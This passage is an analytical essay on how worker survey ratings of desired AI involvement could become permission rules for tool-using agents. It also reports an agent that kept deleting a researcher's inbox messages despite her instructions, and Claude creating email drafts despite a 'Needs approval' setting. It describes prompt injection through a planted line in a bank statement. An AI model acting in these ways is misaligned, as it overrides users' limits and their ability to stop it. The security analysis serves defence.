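The usual measure of agreement among raters is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the total variation in ratings that lies between tasks rather than between people rating the same task. The ICC would be 1 if everybody agreed about each task and the tasks differed, and 0 if the task made no difference to the ratings.

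Shao and colleagues calculated an ICC for automation desire, using a model that also took account of workers' demographics, their use of AI and their attitudes to it. The variance between tasks was 0.066 and the remaining variance was 1.254:

ICC = 0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254) = 0.050

Differences between tasks accounted for only 5% of the variation in ratings that workers' characteristics left unexplained. On the five-point scale, the standard deviation is about 0.26 points between tasks and about 1.12 points among people rating the same task. Workers who strongly agreed that AI relieves people of tedious work gave ratings 0.69 points higher than the model's comparison group, other things being equal. That gap is more than two and a half times the standard deviation between tasks, so a worker's opinion of AI can be a better guide to the rating than the task is.

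Some of the other 95% reflects real differences in the work rather than error. An analyst who handles car loans and one who handles factory loans may give different answers and both be right about their own work. That doesn't help much in writing a rule for "analyse credit data", because the rule would cover both. *From Tool to Agent* concludes from this literature that workers have coherent preferences about AI, which vary across tasks, workers and contexts. The WORKBank figures are much stronger evidence of variation between workers than of variation between tasks.

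Averaging several people's ratings helps, because individual differences partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

reliability = k·ICC / (1 + (k − 1)·ICC)

WORKBank has at most about eight ratings per task. With k = 8, the formula gives 0.40 / 1.35, so if Shao and colleagues had recruited a second, separate group of eight workers for every task, the two sets of averages would correlate at only about 0.30.

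| Workers rating each task | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.51 |
| 76 | 0.80 |

A reliability of 0.80 is a common minimum for measurements people intend to rely on. Reaching it takes 76 workers per task, or about 64,000 ratings for 844 tasks, which is nine times as many as Shao and colleagues collected.

The noise matters most at the top and bottom of a ranking, where a deployer would look first. Small groups of raters produce extreme averages by chance more often than large groups do, so tasks with few raters are overrepresented at both ends. Eight of the twenty tasks that workers least wanted to automate have an average rating of 1.67, or five divided by three, which one would expect from three or six raters.

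Scheduling appointments for tax preparers scored a perfect 5.00, and contacting travel customers scored 1.67. If three people rated each task and the average task scores about 3, the best estimate for each task is only 14% as far from the average as its original score. That puts the two tasks at roughly 3.3 and 2.8, in the same order but much closer together.

WORKBank may be more reliable for comparing tasks within one occupation. The model has no separate term for each worker, so a person who gives low scores to everything adds to the apparent noise. When the same people rate two tasks, that habit affects both ratings and largely cancels out. A claim that tax preparers would hand over scheduling before tax advice could therefore be sounder than a reliability of 0.30 suggests. It would still only rank the tasks, and a permission rule also needs a cutoff.

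O\*NET, the government database that supplied the tasks, has fields alongside each rating in its *Work Activities* data for the number of people the rating is based on, the standard error, a 95% confidence interval and a warning if precision is low. A deployer could require the same information for any involvement rating before using it.

All of these calculations are for automation desire. Shao and colleagues give no ICC for workers' ratings on the Human Agency Scale, and no one else seems to have published one, although anyone could calculate it from the data that Stanford SALT Lab, the group behind WORKBank, released in July 2025. It might well be higher than the ICC for automation desire, because the human involvement a task needs should depend more on the task than a worker's desire to automate it does. But a deployer who assumes this has no reported figure to support the assumption.

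The experts' agreement on the feasible level was 0.511 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below about 0.67. The experts' figure may also overstate their agreement, because the procedure included additional reviews to keep the ratings of each task close together.

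### The "high-signal" tasks

Shao and colleagues describe their ICC of 0.05 as small to moderate and say it confirms that there is a real signal at the task level. They then repeated the analysis on 238 "high-signal" tasks and found an ICC of 0.405. With eight raters, that would give an excellent reliability of about 0.84.

The way they chose the tasks was bound to raise the ICC. A task qualified only if its raters disagreed less than those of the median task and its average rating was further from the overall mean than the median task's. An ICC is high when ratings differ little within tasks and a lot between them.

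If tasks didn't differ at all and every rating were random noise around the same value, some tasks would still, by chance, have raters who agreed with one another and gave ratings far from the average. If the noise followed a bell curve and five people rated each task, the tasks that passed both filters would have an ICC of about 0.37. With eight raters, it would be about 0.21. An ICC of 0.405 in a subset chosen this way is therefore weak evidence that workers agree about those tasks.

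Shao and colleagues also point out that the four zones have nearly the same shares of tasks in the subset as in the full data. The Green Light zone, for example, has 41.6% of the subset and 43.1% of all tasks. This is a reasonable defence of their overall picture of the labour market, but it doesn't show that each task is in the right zone. If a new survey moved a hundred tasks out of the Green Light zone and a hundred others into it, the zone's share would stay the same, but a deployer who had set permissions by zone would have the wrong permissions for two hundred tasks.

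### Asking a language model instead

Simulated workers are a tempting substitute when surveying 76 workers per task is too expensive. Ranjit and colleagues checked GPT-4o's simulated ratings more carefully than most researchers have.

Adding GPT-4o to the human raters as one more worker raised the average ICC across the worker survey from 0.634 to 0.742, an increase of 0.108. Adding a shuffled version instead, which kept GPT-4o's overall mix of ratings but broke their connection to the tasks, raised it by 0.079. The difference is statistically significant, so GPT-4o's ratings reflected something about the tasks. But ratings with no connection to the tasks produced an increase nearly three-quarters as large.

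The 0.634 for humans isn't comparable to WORKBank's much lower 0.05. Ranjit and colleagues calculated their figure task by task and averaged it over a long and varied list of statements. Workers can apparently score well on such a measure by agreeing that a task is important and isn't pointless, even if they would say the same of every task they do.

On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's ratings differed from a worker's by 1.10 points on average, only slightly more than the roughly 1.02 points by which workers differed from one another. This is a modest achievement, because workers disagree so much. GPT-4o's ratings were also more uniform and more optimistic than people's. It gave lawyers' drafting of wills and contracts a pointlessness score of 0 out of 4, while human raters averaged 1.93. It scored classifying survey data at 0.40 for needing emotional awareness, judgement and similar human abilities,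 compared with a human average of 3.20. Ranjit and colleagues think both GPT-4o's and people's ratings can be reasonable in different contexts, and they advise treating the simulated ratings as an approximation of how people answer, not as the truth about a task.

Asking GPT-4o more often wouldn't solve the problem. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters make separate errors, which cancel out when averaged. Seventy-six answers from one model share many of the same errors, so their average would be very stable but no closer to what workers think. The model's ratings could still help in designing a survey, for instance by identifying tasks described so vaguely that its answer changes when the wording is slightly altered.

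### Better ways to ask

Three established methods could fix some of these problems, though each suits a different kind of question.

Structured expert judgement is for questions that have a right answer. In Roger Cooke's version, experts give estimates with uncertainty ranges, and the organiser includes some questions whose answers are already known. Experts who do well on those, with ranges that are neither too wide nor too narrow, get more weight in the final estimate. For an agent that assesses loans, a suitable question would be "Of the next 100 memos this agent drafts, how many will contain an error that changes the risk grade?" The bank could check some of the answers within weeks. The method can't be used to find out what analysts want, because there is no known answer to score them against.

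Choice experiments are well suited to measuring preferences. An analyst would choose between two arrangements instead of rating collaboration from 1 to 5. In the first, the agent might send decisions on loans under $10,000 by itself and ask about the rest, making about five approval requests a day. In the second, it might ask about every loan, making forty requests a day. By varying the details across many pairs, researchers can estimate how much each detail matters, including how many interruptions people would accept for more control. The answers would also be much closer to a permission rule than "moderate collaboration" is.

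There is some evidence that such choices match real ones. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments against Real-World Behavior* (2015), by Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto, compared survey answers with votes in Swiss towns where residents had decided on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. The researchers showed respondents pairs of imaginary applicants and estimated how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, affected support. On average, the estimates were within two percentage points of the effects in the real votes. Voting on a stranger's application differs greatly from supervising software all day, so the method would need its own test at work, preferably with analysts who have used the agent for a few weeks. The method also wouldn't stop people from answering strategically if they knew that the results would set the rules.

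In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, participants answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually over two or more rounds. An analyst who had pictured only car loans might revise a rating after reading about a factory loan that went wrong. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a manager. But people may also move towards the middle answer just because they have seen it, so the organiser should keep the first-round answers and record why people changed them. If veterans and novices still disagree after reading each other's reasons, the disagreement probably doesn't come from misunderstanding the question.

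## Whose answer should count when people disagree?

Better questions would resolve some disagreements. But an analyst, the analyst's manager and a loan applicant can understand a question the same way and still answer it differently, because they know different things and a mistake would affect them in different ways. A deployer that needs one rule has to decide whose answers to use and how to combine them.

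### Workers and experts

Shao and colleagues gave each of the 844 WORKBank tasks two levels on the Human Agency Scale, one by majority vote among its workers and one by majority vote among its experts. The two levels matched for 26.9% of the tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than experts did for 47.5%, and experts chose more for the remaining tasks, about a quarter of the total.

A match on 26.9% of tasks is low, since two people picking among five levels at random would match 20% of the time, and more often if both favoured the middle levels. Some of the mismatch must be noise, because with so few raters per task, one vote can change the result. The experts also disagreed among themselves (their alpha was 0.511), so even a worker who knew the right level for every task would often have contradicted one of them.

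The two groups also answered different questions, since the experts judged only what was feasible. Suppose an expert rates trip planning H1 because an AI agent can do it alone, and a travel agent rates it H3 because customers get better trips when someone who knows the hotels reviews the plan. Both ratings can be right. Researchers would have to ask both groups both questions to find out how much of the gap comes from this difference.

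In five of the ten occupations with the widest gaps, experts mostly chose H1. Employers who listened only to the experts would be most tempted to remove people from these jobs. Workers' wishes would give those employers little guidance, since the tasks workers want to hand over are only slightly more likely to be the ones experts think AI can do (a correlation of 0.17). Shao and colleagues expect the ratings to shift as AI improves. If the experts' levels fall and the workers' don't, the gap will widen even though nobody has changed their mind about the work.

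### Workers and developers

Ranjit and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. They asked both workers and developers the Human Agency Scale question about tasks from the same pool. Their paper doesn't report results for that question, but they have made both datasets public, so other researchers may be able to calculate the gap between the two groups' answers.

They did publish how far the two groups differed on the traits each group wanted in an AI system. In the human ratings, the widest gap was over whether AI should explain its decisions or make them quickly and automatically, at an average of 1.37 points on a five-point scale. The narrowest gap, over simple versus comprehensive answers, was 0.82 points.

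These figures overstate the disagreement between workers and developers. They average the size of each difference and ignore its direction, so random noise can only push them up. Two workers rating the same statement differed by about 1.0 point, and two developers by about 1.3. With three raters on each side, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly two-thirds of a point on a trait even if the groups didn't differ on it.

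One trait, whether an AI system should follow rules strictly or be tolerant, bears directly on permission rules. Ranjit and colleagues conclude that developers want strict systems and workers want tolerant ones. But their figures by sector, which come from GPT-4o's simulated ratings, seem to show the opposite. They subtracted the developers' rating from the workers' on a scale where strict is the high end, and got +1.27 for community and social service. Taken literally, that means the simulated workers wanted stricter systems. A deployer shouldn't use the result to decide how rigid an agent's rules should be until this discrepancy is resolved.

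### What managers say about review

The best recent evidence on managers gives no sign that they think review is unimportant, even though employers pay for human involvement and might be expected to want less of it than their staff do. The evidence comes from *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026), which used a quarterly survey of company heads by ZEW, a German economic research institute. Between June and August 2026, 1,435 firms in manufacturing and the information economy took part.

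Rost and Stephany asked the managers to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. About half, chosen at random, read about standardised tasks such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer enquiries. The others read about tasks that call for judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. The survey then asked both groups to rate how important it would be for a person to critically review the AI's results, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very), and 1,359 managers gave a usable answer.

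Managers rated the importance of review at 4.32 on average for standardised tasks and about 0.15 points higher for complex ones. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the maximum rating of 5 left little room for a larger one. Complexity mattered more to managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring someone, which was 0.54 points lower for complex tasks. Managers at firms that used more kinds of AI rated review as slightly more important, so there is no sign here that experience with AI makes firms less concerned about checking it.

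Rating review as important doesn't commit a manager to staffing it. A manager could answer 5 and then give one employee ten minutes a day to check four hundred outputs. Rost and Stephany didn't ask who would do the reviewing, how many results they would look at, or whether the AI would have to wait for them. They also asked about AI applications in general, not agents that act by themselves, and they note that the managers were responding to a hypothetical scenario.

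Surveys by companies that serve the technology industry are weaker evidence. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 technology professionals and found that 63% rarely or never let agents finish tasks without human intervention (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). That figure describes current practice, and many of the respondents were programmers, not employers.

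The news site VentureBeat asked its readers and panel members whether agents may change live software without human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July 2026 to 42% in August. Companies may have become more cautious, but the rise could also reflect who answered, because respondents chose to take part, the two months had separate samples, and August's had only 140 people. A requirement based on July's answers would have been quite different from one based on August's.

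Workers and their own employers did not answer the same question about the same tasks in any of these surveys. The German managers answered about two broad kinds of entry-level work, while WORKBank's American workers answered about specific O\*NET tasks on a different scale, so subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless. A bank could run the comparison in an afternoon by asking its credit analysts and its head of lending which of the agent's actions should wait for a person.

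### What each side can claim

Workers know the job, including the parts nobody wrote down, so their answers are evidence about what the task needs. They also have to live with the arrangement, which gives them a claim to be heard even when they know no more than anyone else.

Interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, reported in *From Tool to Agent*, show how workers can be affected by which decisions are left to AI. The doctors used AI as an assistant. It flagged a possible problem on a scan, for instance, and they decided what to do. The bankers were worse off because an automated system approved or refused the loan and they had to explain the decision to the customer. The researchers call this an accountability–authority asymmetry, meaning that the worker still answers for an outcome that the AI system now decides.

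The workers' strongest argument seems to be that if the bank expects an analyst to answer for a refusal, the analyst should be able to stop it. This argument doesn't depend on the workers being right about the technology. If the bank prefers to let the agent decide alone, it should also take over the explaining and the blame. The argument doesn't entitle analysts to keep every task they now have. An analyst can know a job well without knowing how an agent fails at it, and people whose jobs are at stake have reasons to overstate how much they are needed.

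Employers have a good claim to decide how closely people watch an agent, because they can be held liable for its mistakes. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800 in all.

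The employer also pays for the oversight, which takes two hours of an analyst's day if each of forty approvals takes three minutes. But liability makes an employer careful only about harm that somebody notices, traces to the agent and complains about. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, but an applicant whom an agent wrongly refuses may assume that the bank had a good reason and not complain.

Customers and patients often bear the worst of a mistake, but the surveys mostly leave them out. WORKBank has no ratings from loan applicants. Ranjit and colleagues asked workers and developers, and Rost and Stephany asked managers. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed the general public, but respondents answered as people handing over a task, so a scenario about screening job applicants captures the screener's view. Yet Plumb reports that in VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations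 test their AI before release said something had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year.

Asking customers isn't especially hard. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center found that 60% of American adults would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Opinions may well have changed since, and a hospital can't tell from patients' discomfort which step a doctor should approve. But patients could be asked about the same concrete choices as staff.

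A harder problem is deciding whose answers to leave out. Many democratic theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that, taken seriously, this principle would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything. A bank's lending rules, for example, affect applicants, their employees, depositors and neighboring shops. Applicants also disagree among themselves, since someone who needs money by Friday may care more about a fast decision than about having a person check it.

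These claims suggest splitting the question into parts before combining any answers. Whether the agent misreads factory accounts is a matter of fact, so the analysts' experience and the bank's test results should count and the applicant's opinion shouldn't. The analysts should mostly judge how many interruptions a working day can hold, though the bank is paying. The analysts and the bank can't decide alone how much risk of a wrongful refusal is acceptable, because the applicants are the ones refused. Someone has to speak for the applicants on that question, such as a panel of customers, a consumer group or a regulator.

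That person is usually left out, and workers often are too. Ranjit and colleagues observe that managers, vendors and technical teams normally decide which tasks to give to AI, and how far to automate them, before workers can take part. Whether workers have a legal right to be consulted is a separate question.

### Nine ratings, four results

Even within one group, somebody has to combine many answers into one. Suppose nine analysts rate how much human involvement a task needs, and their honest ratings are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Now suppose the two analysts whose honest rating is 4 suspect that the result will be too low, so they both report 5.

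| Way of combining | Honest ratings | Both 4s become 5s |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | H2 | H5 |
| Mean | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| Median (the middle rating) | H3 | H3 |
| Third-highest rating | H4 | H5 |
| Highest rating (most protective) | H5 | H5 |

Choosing the most common answer works worst. When two people each changed their answer by one level, the result jumped from almost no involvement to continuous involvement. This method also ignores how close answers are, so it counts 4 and 5 as separate answers even though they reflect similar opinions. This matters for WORKBank because Shao and colleagues used a majority vote, and with five levels to choose from, the level with the most votes will often not have a majority.

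The mean moves less, but anyone can pull it toward the rating they want by exaggerating. The two analysts wanted 4 and moved the mean a little closer to it. Colleagues who want less involvement can do the same in the other direction, and if everybody exaggerated, the ratings would be four 1s, a 3 and four 5s. The mean would be 3, which looks reasonable, but the bank would no longer know what eight of its nine analysts thought. Francis Galton made the same complaint about juries that average their estimates of damages. In *One Vote, One Value*, a 1907 letter to *Nature*, he wrote that averaging gives "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", and he recommended the median.

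The median stays at 3 because it depends only on how many ratings lie on each side of it. An analyst whose rating is 4 is already above the median, and reporting 5 instead doesn't change that. The analyst can move the median only by reporting a rating below 3. Reporting 1, for example, would lower the median to 2, which is further from what the analyst wants.

Hervé Moulin showed how general this is in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980). He studied voting rules that use only people's favourite options, treat all voters alike, and never choose an option when everyone would prefer another. If nobody can ever gain under such a rule by misreporting their favourite, the rule is a kind of median. The organiser adds a fixed set of extra ballots, one fewer than the number of voters, and takes the median of all the ballots.

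With nine analysts, the organiser adds eight extra ballots, and their placement determines how cautious the rule is. If four are at H1 and four at H5, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median of the analysts' ratings. If all eight are at H5, the result is the highest rating any analyst gave. If six are at H5 and two at H1, the result is the third-highest rating, so the rule sets a given level only if at least three analysts chose that level or a higher one.

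The third-highest rating did move in the table, from H4 to H5. The two analysts who exaggerated wanted H4 and would have got it by being honest, so exaggerating left them worse off. This is consistent with Moulin's result that people can't benefit from lying, even though their lies can change the outcome.

The most protective rule also passes Moulin's test, and it is appealing when a mistake could ruin somebody, but it lets one person decide for everyone. If one analyst in ten would answer 5 for any task, a panel of nine has a 61% chance of including such a person, and a panel of twenty has an 88% chance. The bank's rules would therefore become stricter as it asked more people. Requiring three people to agree is a sensible compromise for a panel of nine, although the choice of three is a judgement about risk and can't be derived from a theorem.

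### Where Moulin's assumptions fail

Moulin assumed that the options lie on a line and that each person has one favourite point, liking options less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. They are plausible for office temperature, but less so for working with an agent.

One of the analysts who answered 5 might most want to do the credit assessment personally and, failing that, prefer to hand it over completely and do something else. The worst outcome for this analyst is the middle of the scale, which at this bank means spending all day approving memos someone else wrote. The analyst's preferences therefore have two peaks, one at each end of the scale. An honest answer gives a median of 3, the outcome the analyst likes least. Answering 1 lowers the median to 2, which the analyst prefers, so the analyst can gain by lying even when the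 bank uses the median. If many workers feel this way, a choice experiment would serve the bank better than a rating.

Moulin's theorem is also about preferences, so it gives no reason to think the median is correct on a question of fact. If the four analysts who answered 4 or 5 are the ones who have watched the agent misread a factory's accounts, taking the median lets analysts who know less outvote them.

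In that case the bank probably shouldn't combine the nine ratings. Suppose the analysts who answered 4 or 5 handle factory loans and the others handle car loans. The median is 4.5 among the factory-loan analysts and 2 among the car-loan analysts, so H3 would be too lax for factory loans and too strict for car loans.

However the answers are combined, whoever chooses the respondents can change the result, even if everyone answers honestly. If the bank added three managers who all said 1, the median of the twelve ratings would fall to H2, whereas adding three loan applicants who all said 5 would raise it to H4. Taking a separate median for each group stops the largest group from dominating the others, but the bank must still decide how to combine the three medians.

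It should make and publish that decision before it collects any answers. A manager who picks the method after seeing the nine honest ratings can make the result H2, H3, H4 or H5, and can still truthfully say that the analysts were consulted.

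## How could an answer be translated into permissions?

Suppose a bank has combined its analysts' ratings and settled on H4 for assessing credit risk. An engineer must then turn that level into rules that software can apply to individual tool calls. Current permission systems can pause an action until a person responds. They are much worse at making a person and an agent work together, which is what many survey answers describe.

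### From tool call to decision

In a tool call, the model names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email. A host program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside services list the operations they offer and receive calls to them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

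The enforcement point sits between the model and the tools. Surapani and colleagues argue that it should check every call when the agent makes it, which security engineers call complete mediation. The alternative is to check once, when the agent starts, and give the agent a password that works for the rest of the session. A credit agent with such a password could look up the analyst's neighbour as well as the loan applicant.

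The check also has to establish whom the agent is acting for. Suppose a junior loan officer may not raise a credit limit, but the bank's agent has credentials that allow it to. The officer could then ask the agent to do it. This is called the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, Surapani and colleagues trace authority along a chain from the user through the deployer and the agent to the tool. Each call has to stay within what the user was entitled to delegate and what the deployer permits.

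Once it has this information, the software can allow the call, deny it and return an error to the model, or ask a person and wait.

No such check enforces an instruction in the agent's prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was text for the model to interpret, and no other software blocked the deletions.

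Attackers can also put instructions in documents that the agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. An applicant could hide a line in a bank statement telling the agent to give the loan the best grade. The model would receive that line as text, just as it receives the bank's instructions, but a rule at the enforcement point would still apply.

### How existing systems turn wishes into rules

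Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users influence an agent's permissions. They recorded how users specify a policy, how the software turns it into internal rules, and how it enforces those rules. Depending on the system, users might write in plain language, pick from options such as "always", "once" and "never", label data as public or private, or write structured rules. Some systems don't let users specify a policy and predict one instead.

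A bank with survey answers would have to choose a method of derivation.

| How the software derives its rules | Proposals | What the bank would do |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the user's own rules exactly | 9 | Have analysts write the rules |
| AI predicts rules from the request or context | 7 | Let a model guess which steps need an analyst |
| AI turns the user's stated wishes into rules | 4 | Have a model interpret "considerable collaboration" |
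| A fixed procedure translates the user's choices | 2 | Draw up a table that assigns rules to each level |

One proposal appears in three rows, and another derives no internal rules at all.

A fixed table would be the easiest for an auditor to check, since the same level always produces the same rules. But whoever fills in the table makes most of the important decisions, and the analysts who answered the survey may never see it. A language model could use the reasons analysts gave in their own words, but it might produce different rules if run again.

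Twelve of the 21 systems enforce their rules without relying on AI. Most of the others use a model to judge whether a call complies or to write the code that checks it. None of the developers has formally proved that their enforcement software works correctly. Michael and Roesner also found that no proposal fully combines low effort for users, formally precise rules and enforcement without AI. The bank wants roughly that combination, since it hopes to get enforceable rules from analysts who only picked a number from 1 to 5.

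Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission attached, and they found no way to grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permissions to set. OpenAI's Codex let users turn on an AI reviewer, but only for all tools at once.

A limit set through a settings menu may not be enforced, as researchers found with Anthropic's Claude chatbot. With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser log showed that the request was marked as not requiring approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the prompt. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked",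 so a user who wanted to approve every draft had no way to ensure this. Before telling analysts that an agent will ask for their approval, a deployer should test that it does.

### Two languages for writing rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a system whose rules have four parts: an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for calls that the rule blocks. A bank that wants a person to check the grades of business loans but not car loans could write:

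```
forbid set_risk_grade
  when { loan_type == "business" },
  fallback request user inspection

allow set_risk_grade
  when { loan_type == "car" },
  fallback return "Not permitted"
```

Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that no rule covers. With these two rules, Progent would let the agent grade a car loan by itself, send a business loan to a person and refuse a mortgage. Conditions can also compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. When Progent blocks a call, the fallback can end the agent's run, ask the user what to do, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else. Progent has no separate "ask" effect, so a rule that sends a call to the user has to forbid the call and set user inspection as the fallback.

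Organisations can add rules that hold for every task. Progent applies these first and uses a task's own rules only for tool calls that the organisation's rules don't settle. A bank should therefore use its organisation-wide rules mainly for prohibitions. If those rules allowed all email, a task's stricter rule for emails about credit decisions would have no effect.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, build each rule from a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. In their introductory example, an agent has to get the user's confirmation before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. A credit rule in the same form might be:

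```
rule @wait_for_analyst
trigger save_memo
check !analyst_has_written_view
enforce stop
end
```

The agent's attempt to save its memo triggers the rule. The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule ends the agent's run if the analyst hasn't yet written a view of the borrower. Instead of `stop`, the rule could use `user_inspection`, which asks the user whether to proceed, or `invoke_action`, which carries out an action chosen in advance. The remaining option, `llm_self_examine`, has the language model reconsider its planned action. It is no use for a rule about human involvement because no person takes part.

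When no rule covers a tool, Progent blocks the call, while AgentSpec lets it run because AgentSpec's rules act only when triggered. A bank working from survey answers should probably prefer Progent's default, since no survey will have covered every tool.

Progent and AgentSpec also differ in what their conditions can check. Progent's conditions cover only the arguments of the call itself, so the rule for business loans works only if the grading tool has a field for loan type. AgentSpec's checks are small Python functions that can also examine the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. Somebody has to write `analyst_has_written_view`, though, and an auditor who reads only the rule can't tell whether the function requires a reasoned paragraph or accepts a single character.

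A language model can write these functions, but it misses cases. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules to stop a robot agent from doing dangerous things, such as pouring water on a laptop. The rules rarely flagged anything safe (95.56% precision), but they missed more than a quarter of the hazards (70.96% recall).

Enforcing well-chosen rules is much less of a problem than choosing them. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant malicious instructions. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed its normal work. This result doesn't show whether Progent sends the right decisions to a person. Progent would strictly enforce even a policy that translated a survey answer badly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations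 of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing these by hand is error-prone even with the checking tools that Shi and colleagues provide.

### Rules for one task

Shao and colleagues note that judging the risk of a loan, the credit analyst's task in WORKBank, involves data analysis, risk evaluation and decision-making. At an imaginary bank, an agent doing the task might have six tools:

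| Tool | What it does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `get_statements` | Fetches accounts and bank statements | The agent reads another customer's records |
| `pull_credit_report` | Requests a report from a credit bureau | A needless enquiry stays on the applicant's record |
| `calculate_ratios` | Compares debts with income, for example | A wrong figure ends up in the memo |
| `save_memo` | Saves a written assessment | The memo misleads whoever decides |
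| `set_risk_grade` | Enters the grade in the loan system | The bank refuses or misprices a loan |
| `send_email` | Writes to the applicant | The applicant gets a decision nobody approved |

It isn't clear that the survey answer covers all six. The task ends once someone has determined the risk, so it doesn't include emailing the applicant. O\*NET lists generating financial ratios and preparing reports on credit risk as separate tasks for credit analysts, and workers might rate those differently. Suppose the bank applies a single level to everything except email, which it blocks until someone has decided about it separately. Its rules might then look like this:

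| Tool | H1 | H2 | H4 | H5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_statements` | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| `pull_credit_report` | Allow | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| `calculate_ratios` | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| `save_memo` | Allow | Allow | Deny until the analyst has written a view | Deny |
| `set_risk_grade` | Allow | Ask if the grade means a refusal | Ask | Deny |
| `send_email` | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |

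Even at H1, "allow" should apply only to the current applicant's file. H1 means that the agent can do the task without a person, not that it may read any file. In Progent, the engineer would add a condition that the customer number must match the loan in question.

H2 means that the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best, but the level doesn't specify which input. The rules above have a person confirm refusals, because a wrong refusal hurts the applicant and the bank may never find out. The analysts may have been thinking of a different input, such as telling the agent at the start which accounts are out of date. In that case, the approval prompt would come too late to provide the input the agent needs.

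At H4, the agent can't complete the task successfully without human input. An analyst can approve a grade without contributing anything to it, so the agent has to wait for the analyst's own written view of the borrower before it saves a memo, rather than just ask for approval. Having the analyst write first also makes it harder for the agent's wording to shape the analyst's opinion. Rules about tools offer little other protection against that, because they apply equally to one-sided and balanced memos. Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't handle attacks that work through an agent's text.

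At H5, the agent can't function without continuous human involvement. Stopping it from saving or grading anything is probably closer to what workers meant than making it ask before every call, which would give the analyst fifty prompts for one loan if the agent's log has fifty entries. With saving and grading blocked, the analyst would write the memo, set the grade and use the agent to look things up. This involves the analyst far more than the H4 rules do but produces fewer approval prompts, so the number of prompts is a bad measure of involvement.

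Another engineer could fill in the table differently and defend every choice.

### Why equal partnership doesn't fit

There is no column for H3, equal partnership, although workers in many occupations chose that level most often. Allow, ask and deny only determine what happens to an action the agent has already proposed, so the person can at most accept or refuse it. An equal partner would also suggest things, change half-finished work and hand parts of it back.

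Setting every call to "ask" would make the analyst an approver. Dividing the calls, so that the agent collects the figures and the analyst sets the grade, would give them separate jobs. Neither would be improving the other's work, though this division may be a sensible way to run a credit department.

A more promising rule would have the analyst and the agent each record a grade before seeing the other's. The software would block the final grade until the analyst had explained any difference between the two. AgentSpec could probably enforce this, because its checks can search the agent's earlier steps for both grades and the explanation. However, an analyst in a hurry could satisfy the rule by entering any grade and writing "see memo" as the explanation, without thinking through the loan with the agent.

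H3 is also partly a claim about results, since the analyst and the agent have to do better together than apart. Checking a single call can't establish that. The bank would have to compare loans graded by analysts alone, by the agent alone and by both together. It could legitimately require H3 as a target and measure it every year, but that would not be a permission rule.

### Roles instead of levels

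Feng and colleagues define their five levels of autonomy by the role the user plays, and they list the controls that an agent must offer for each role. Applied to the credit task, the roles would look like this:

| User's role | What the analyst does | Controls the agent must offer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the assessment and calls on the agent for particular jobs | The user manages the plan and starts or approves each action |
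| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and edits the agent's memo | Either side can hand over control, and both can see progress |
| Consultant | Offers expertise and requests changes, but doesn't take over | Ways to give detailed feedback as well as approval |
| Approver | Resolves problems and signs off important actions | Approval prompts, with conditions the user can set |
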